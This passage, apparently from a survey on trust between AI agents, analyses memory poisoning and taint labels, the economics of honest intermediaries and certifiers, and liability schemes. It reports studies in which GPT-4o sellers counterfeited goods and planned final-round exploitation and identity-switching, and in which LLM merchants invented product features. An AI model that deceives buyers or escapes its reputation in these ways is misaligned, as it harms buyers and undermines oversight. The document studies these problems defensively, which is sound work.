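| w_t = 0.35, w_s = 0.45 | 0.544 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The false memories led by 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions. The lower trust weight was too small to stop them. The higher weight excluded most of them, but in a separate test without false memories it also excluded every piece of true evidence that came from an untrusted source. The agent then usually replied that it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but no more useful to a buyer.

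Karunanidhi concludes from an experiment with only two weights that no weight would work, and suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the agent reads. Nobody has tested such a limit, and it would have to be strict, because the false memories that cut accuracy to 30% took up only three of the 15 places.

**Outputs tend to become untrusted.** If each input has a 10% chance of being untrusted, a result based on 20 inputs stays trusted only 12% of the time. Some of those inputs may not affect the result. *Flowsh* (2026), which labels files that agents use, allows an output to inherit the label of a file that had no influence on it.

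*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this drift without language models. Five agents shared 20-step tasks, and an agent that had handled marked data marked everything it did afterwards. The marks stood for secrecy, but low trust spreads by the same rule. When four steps introduced marked data, sending messages through a central coordinator left about five percentage points more steps marked than sending them directly.

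Letting all agents talk directly removed this excess, and giving the marked steps to a few agents helped further. R could similarly confine strangers' data to one sub-agent. But no arrangement stopped the drift completely. In Xie and colleagues' tests, direct links between all agents also let false claims spread within a few messages.

**Suppliers lose their privacy.** If R names its supplier, U, the buyer can go straight to U next time. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what an audit can collect and keep. R could disclose U's trust level but hide its name by giving the buyer a cryptographic fingerprint of the name combined with a random number. R would reveal the name and number only in a dispute. The random number stops the buyer from identifying U by computing the fingerprint of every known supplier's name. A third party would have to confirm the trust level, or R could overstate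 it. Customers also couldn't add to U's record while its name stayed hidden.

### When may a check raise a label?

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* permits a consequential action based on untrusted data in two cases:

- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value on which the action depends, such as the payee of a transfer.
- The user approves that particular action. The approval covers one tool, value and amount and works only once, so an attacker can't change the payee afterwards.

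Data's claims about its own trustworthiness don't raise its trust level, and neither do matching copies from untrusted sources. If a trusted tool receives untrusted data, its result is also untrusted. This rule prevents data from gaining trust by passing through a trusted tool, which is how Singh's channel-based trust levels were defeated.

In tests on eight language models, unprotected agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised where the data came from. With these rules, none of the attacks succeeded, and every properly confirmed action still went through. In a related test without confirmation by trusted sources, still no attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

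The zero result depends on the system labelling every source correctly. The rules also cover only actions, so a false price could still influence the advice an agent gives its user.

Confirmation from several sources is less reliable when the sources aren't independent. When attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source to confirm brought the success rate back to zero. When the two sources shared an owner or supplier, counting them as one source also stopped the attacks.

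Suppose U's prices are right 60% of the time, a second source is right 95% of the time, and two independent wrong prices match one time in ten. If the sources agree, the chance that the price is right rises to

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 99.7%

If the second source simply copies U, they always agree and the chance stays at 60%.

The higher label should apply only to what somebody checked. Confirming ten of U's prices is a reason to rely on those ten, but not on the rest of the file or on U's next file. The ten prices could also count as good work on U's own record, which would give it an honest way to earn trust.

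We don't know how often two independent trusted sources are available. A buyer that already has two such sources for the lithium price has little need for U, so the rule is most useful when a value is hard to find but easy to confirm.

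## When does an intermediary have reason to check what it passes on?

A buyer that can't compare independent sources depends on R to check U's data. Checking costs R money, and its customers rarely see whether it has done so. Long before AI agents existed, economists asked when dealers and auditors profit from finding out whether goods are sound and telling buyers the truth.

### Why a middleman can be worth paying

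Suppose it costs $500 to learn to tell good lithium data from bad. A buyer that needs one report would not spend that much, but for R, which buys data for 1,000 reports, the cost is only 50 cents per report. A middleman that trades often also has more to lose from a bad reputation than a one-time seller does. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) analyses a bargaining model in which sellers know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, and shows that an expert middleman can raise total welfare in every equilibrium.

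The middleman can also discipline its suppliers. In the model in *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality* (Biglaiser and Friedman, 1994), it drops producers whose goods fall short, because selling those goods would damage its own reputation. U might lose one customer if a buyer complained, but it would lose access to all of R's customers if R dropped it.

Used cars provide some evidence. *Intermediaries and Product Quality in Used Car Markets* (Biglaiser, Li and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 5.5 million sales in Virginia. For cars of the same model, year, trim and mileage, dealers charged more than private sellers. The gap peaked at $3,500 to $4,000 for six-year-old cars, which cost about $12,000 at a dealer. As a share of the price, the premium kept rising until cars were ten years old. Hidden defects explain this rise more easily than dealers' financing and convenience do, because defects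 become more common with age. In separate data from Pennsylvania, buyers were less likely to resell a car soon after purchase if it came from a dealer.

Dealers might instead be better at matching good cars with buyers who will pay for quality. Biglaiser and colleagues find more support for expertise but can't rule out matching. The premium isn't entirely a payment for quality, since Li, Murry and colleagues find in *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* that dealers also have greater bargaining power.

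An expert middleman can even make suppliers careless. In *Middlemen* (Biglaiser and Li, 2018), a seller first decides how much effort to put into a product. The middleman then inspects it and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the inspection is perfect, buyers infer that any seller who approaches them directly has a bad product. The middleman can therefore offer very little even for a good one, and a seller who foresees this makes the minimum effort. U would face this problem if every buyer knew that R had already had the chance to buy U's data.

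### When does honesty pay?

Suppose R earns a profit of 1 per job when it buys sound data and checks them. Passing on cheap, unchecked work saves it 3. R values each future job at 0.95 times the one before (its discount factor), so if it keeps its customers, its future business is worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

Let q be the chance that buyers catch R when it skips a check, and suppose R then loses all its business. Skipping gains 3 and costs 19q on average, so honesty pays only if

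q > 3/19, or about 16%

An intermediary earns a profit of π per job, saves s by skipping a check and has a discount factor of δ. It does better by checking if the chance q that buyers catch a skipped check is greater than s(1 − δ) / (δπ). The same condition holds whether the alternative is to skip one check or all of them. For example, if π = 1, s = 3 and δ = 0.95, an agent that skips every check earns 4 per job until buyers catch it, which is worth 4 / (0.05 + 0.95q) in total. Always checking is worth 20, including the current job, so the two are equal when q is 3/19.

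The result depends heavily on what R loses when buyers catch it:

| What happens when buyers catch R | R's loss | Chance of detection needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| It loses all its business | 19 | 16% |
| It returns under a new name, at a cost of 4 | 4 | 75% |
| It loses a tenth of its future business | 1.9 | No chance is high enough |
| It was about to close anyway | 0 | No chance is high enough |

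If buyers notice only 5% of skipped checks, R's expected loss from skipping one is 0.95, well below the 3 it saves. R would need to earn about 3.2 per honest job, instead of 1, for honesty to be more profitable. Higher pay can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if R would lose that pay when caught.

If whitewashing (returning under a new name) costs R less than 3 in fees and lost business, R profits from cheating even when buyers are certain to notice.

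Suppose R's operator secretly plans to close on a fixed date. Working backwards from the last job shows that R should skip a check whenever q, the probability of detection, times the value of its remaining jobs is less than 3. That value includes what R can gain by skipping checks on those jobs. If detection is certain, R skips the check only on its last job. If the probability is 50%, it skips checks on the last three jobs, and at 20%, on the last eleven.

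Buyers could punish R more harshly, but a bad report doesn't prove that R skipped a check, because even an honest R gets 5% of its reports wrong. If customers left for good after the first bad report, the value of an honest R's future business would fall from 19 to about 9. A punishment severe enough to deter cheating can therefore also remove much of what R gains by being honest.

### Certifiers that take bribes or say very little

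A buyer could instead rely on a specialist that inspects data without selling them, but the specialist faces a similar temptation. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a market where a new producer arrives each period with a good whose value is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1. A certifier charges a fee p for an honest inspection, which costs the certifier c. It can instead skip the inspection and take a bribe to certify the good as worth $1. Buyers discover the true quality after use, and never trust the certifier again after one false certificate.

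1. Goods without a certificate sell for p on average, so only producers whose goods are worth at least 2p pay for an honest one.
2. The certifier's expected profit from honesty is therefore (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.
3. A producer with a poor good could sell it for p without a certificate or for $1 with a false one, so it would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p.
4. If the certifier gets the full value of the bribe, it stays honest when δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) is at least 1 − p.

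This is R's honesty condition when detection is certain. With a discount factor of 0.95, free inspections and a fee of 10 cents, the certifier's future business is worth 19 × 0.08 = $1.52, more than the 90-cent bribe, so it stays honest. If the fee is 5 cents, the certifier takes the bribe, because its future business is worth about 86 cents and the bribe is 95 cents.

Competition can have the same effect as a low fee. If two certifiers share the work equally for a fee of 10 cents, each has only 76 cents of future business to protect. If a single certifier does all the work but buyers discover only half of its false certificates, its expected loss is also 76 cents. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees and tends towards monopoly.

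An honest monopoly certifier may still reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in a class of markets it earns the most by disclosing only whether a good meets a minimum standard. Suppose goods are again worth between $0 and $1, and buyers assume that any good without a certificate is worthless. If every good passes, the certificate tells buyers nothing about which goods are better, but a certified good sells for the average value of 50 cents, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. In Strausz's model with free inspections, a certifier that reports exact values earns at most 12.5 cents per good, about a quarter as much, by charging 25 cents to half of the producers.

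Sellers may prefer coarse certificates too. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to disclose. A "verified" badge on an agent's card could therefore be honest but give buyers almost no useful information.

Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while in Strausz's model competition makes certifiers easier to bribe. The results are compatible because Lizzeri studies certifiers who may withhold information but never lie, and Strausz studies certifiers who report exact quality unless they are bribed. A registry for AI agents could address both withholding and bribery by letting several certifiers compete and requiring each to post a deposit larger than any likely bribe. The registry would still need a way to detect false certificates.

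### Do language models respond to these incentives?

The honesty condition describes an operator that compares profits and losses, but the operator may let R, a language model, decide how carefully to check. Two simulations from 2026 tested whether language models respond to penalties, though the models acted as sellers describing their own products, not as intermediaries passing on other agents' work.

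In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality one. Buyers learned the true quality after buying and rated the seller up or down.

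In a second version, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a "warrant", an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who lied under a warrant earned 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance of a challenge, so honesty paid more when p exceeded 1/4.

| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
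|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

GPT-4o lied in about 13% of sales without warrants and 3% with them, but expected losses can't explain the difference. The buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, so neither a bad rating nor a missing warrant lost a seller any sales. A seller maximizing only profit would have lied about every product in both versions and never warranted a false claim, so GPT-4o was responding to something else in the rules.

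Other changes to the set-up had equally large effects. When sellers could exchange messages and received news of financial trouble, counterfeit sales under ratings alone fell to between 7 and 10 per run. When the news was about a price war, warrants made little difference (8.0 counterfeit sales with them and 9.8 without).

Before sellers acted, Lei and colleagues also asked them about their intentions. In the market with ratings only, the answers showed an intention to exploit the final rounds in every case and to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. The sellers understood both weaknesses of the honesty condition, but asking about a tactic may have suggested it to them.

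In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a penalty to a bad reputation. Thirty merchants, all run by the same language model, wrote listings for real products over six rounds. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features and competed with sellers of similar goods. The researchers tested four models. Even when merchants were told to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

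The platform in this simulation receives only complaints, some of them mistaken, and no confirmation of which claims are true. It lowers a seller's reputation, which reduces their sales, when complaints exceed a threshold just above the usual rate of mistakes. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this threshold but lost 9% under a flat penalty on every complaint.

The penalty alone hardly changed how often merchants lied. They lied less only when, after their score dropped, they also received a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Compared with merchants that faced no penalty and received a generic note, the share of false additions fell by 0.57 and 0.62 in the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 in the other two. When merchants didn't retain the note, they went back to lying as soon as their reputations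 recovered.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty. But the note's wording may explain much of it, because a version shown in every round made merchants honest even when they lost nothing by lying. A platform could send such a note with each score, but a dishonest operator could remove it before its agent read it.

The penalty still protects buyers by moving sales away from merchants that lie. R's operator can also see the lost sales in its accounts and change R's instructions, even if R never connects those losses with skipped checks. Both studies used only models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make that connection without help.

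A good reputation may also make cheating harder to detect. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine highly rated sellers less closely, so that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about the lowest-rated seller as about the highest-rated one. At that ratio, if buyers caught 40% of the lowest-rated agent's skipped checks, they would catch under 9% of the highest-rated agent's. That is below the 16% at which checking becomes worthwhile for R, so the most trusted intermediary would have the least reason to check. To offset this, the platform penalises highly rated sellers more heavily for the same number of complaints. Nobody has measured the ratio in a market of AI agents.

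### Making the intermediary pay for the harm

Liability adds a loss that doesn't depend on future business. If R must pay damages of L when buyers catch it, honesty pays when

q × (19 + L) > 3

At a detection rate of 5%, the damages L must exceed 41. On its last job before closing, R has no future business to lose, so at a detection rate of 20%, L must exceed 15. Liability can therefore deter an operator that plans to leave, if someone can find it and it can pay. Otherwise, it would have to deposit the money in advance.

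Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains, in which A delegates to B and B to C. If each agent acts as an "unthinking router", carrying out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, a misunderstanding or a harmful request can pass down the whole chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for all work further down the chain or stop and ask for renewed authority. Irreversible actions, such as financial trades, would need stricter firebreaks than drafting an email.

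R would have to guarantee U's prices, or ask the buyer whether to go ahead without a guarantee, before its report triggered a large lithium purchase. Asking also works against output laundering, because the buyer learns that R isn't vouching for the prices. But if R asked about every 5-cent file, the buyer would soon start approving requests without reading them.

Making R fully liable could make U less careful. In *Information acquisition, referral, and organization*, Grassi and Ma (2016) study two experts who can refer clients to each other. If the referring expert must bear the other's costs, referrals become efficient, but the expert who receives the client no longer has a reason to work hard. R would therefore need a way to recover its losses from U.

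de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a system for deciding such claims. The parties sign a machine-readable contract that sets out the task, how to judge success and what evidence will count. After the work, a panel of programs and, where necessary, people examines the evidence. The system then decides whether the agent met its obligation, who was at fault, how large the loss was and who should be paid. It also updates a private reliability record for each agent.

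RAILS records each subdelegation as a new obligation, so U would answer to R and R to the buyer. It also grades R's choice of subcontractor. A failure would count less against R if it had hired a data agent with a long good record than if it had hired the cheapest stranger. This gives R a reason to investigate U before anything goes wrong, without treating every failure as negligence. As with signed delegation records, however, R can avoid this accountability by hiding the purchase.

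The central guarantee of RAILS is that no significant payment will rest on evidence weaker than the parties agreed to accept, but evidence that meets that standard can still be false.

Firebreaks and RAILS are proposals, and neither tests whether liability makes agents check more. Lei and colleagues' warrants are the closest mechanism anyone has tested, but they cover a seller's claims about its own products, and the sellers had little financial reason to offer them.

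### Would liability favour large companies?

Suppose every job carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 claim, an expected cost of $50. A company with 10,000 jobs a year can expect about 100 claims, usually within ten or twenty of that number, and can cover them by adding $50 to the price of each job. An operator with ten jobs a year, even if it is just as careful, has about a 10% chance of at least one claim, and a single claim might bankrupt it.

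Two economic models give further grounds for concern. In Strausz's model, honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier does all the certifying. *Middlemen Margins and Globalization* (Bardhan, Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2013) models a market in which only agents above a certain threshold can credibly guarantee quality, and the rest have to sell through them. Liability would raise that threshold if it required large financial reserves.

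Selling through a larger company can help a newcomer, since R's guarantee could bring U customers that would never have hired it directly. But U would give up part of its income, and if R hid U's name, U would gain no record of its own. Recording U's part as a separate obligation would help U build that record.

Insurance would spread the risk for small operators, but the insurer would have to find out how carefully each one checks and would probably charge newcomers more because they have no record. Capping damages at a multiple of the job's price would also help, but it would weaken the incentive to check when an error in a cheap file could cause a large loss.

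The objection is strongest for small purchases, where settling a claim would often cost more than the claim is worth. It is weaker for large, irreversible actions, because the buyer bears the loss if the intermediary can't pay for the damage. A reasonable compromise would make R liable only for data it presents as its own or claims to have checked. A small intermediary that couldn't afford to guarantee U's prices could then sell them cheaply, with U's name and the label "unchecked".
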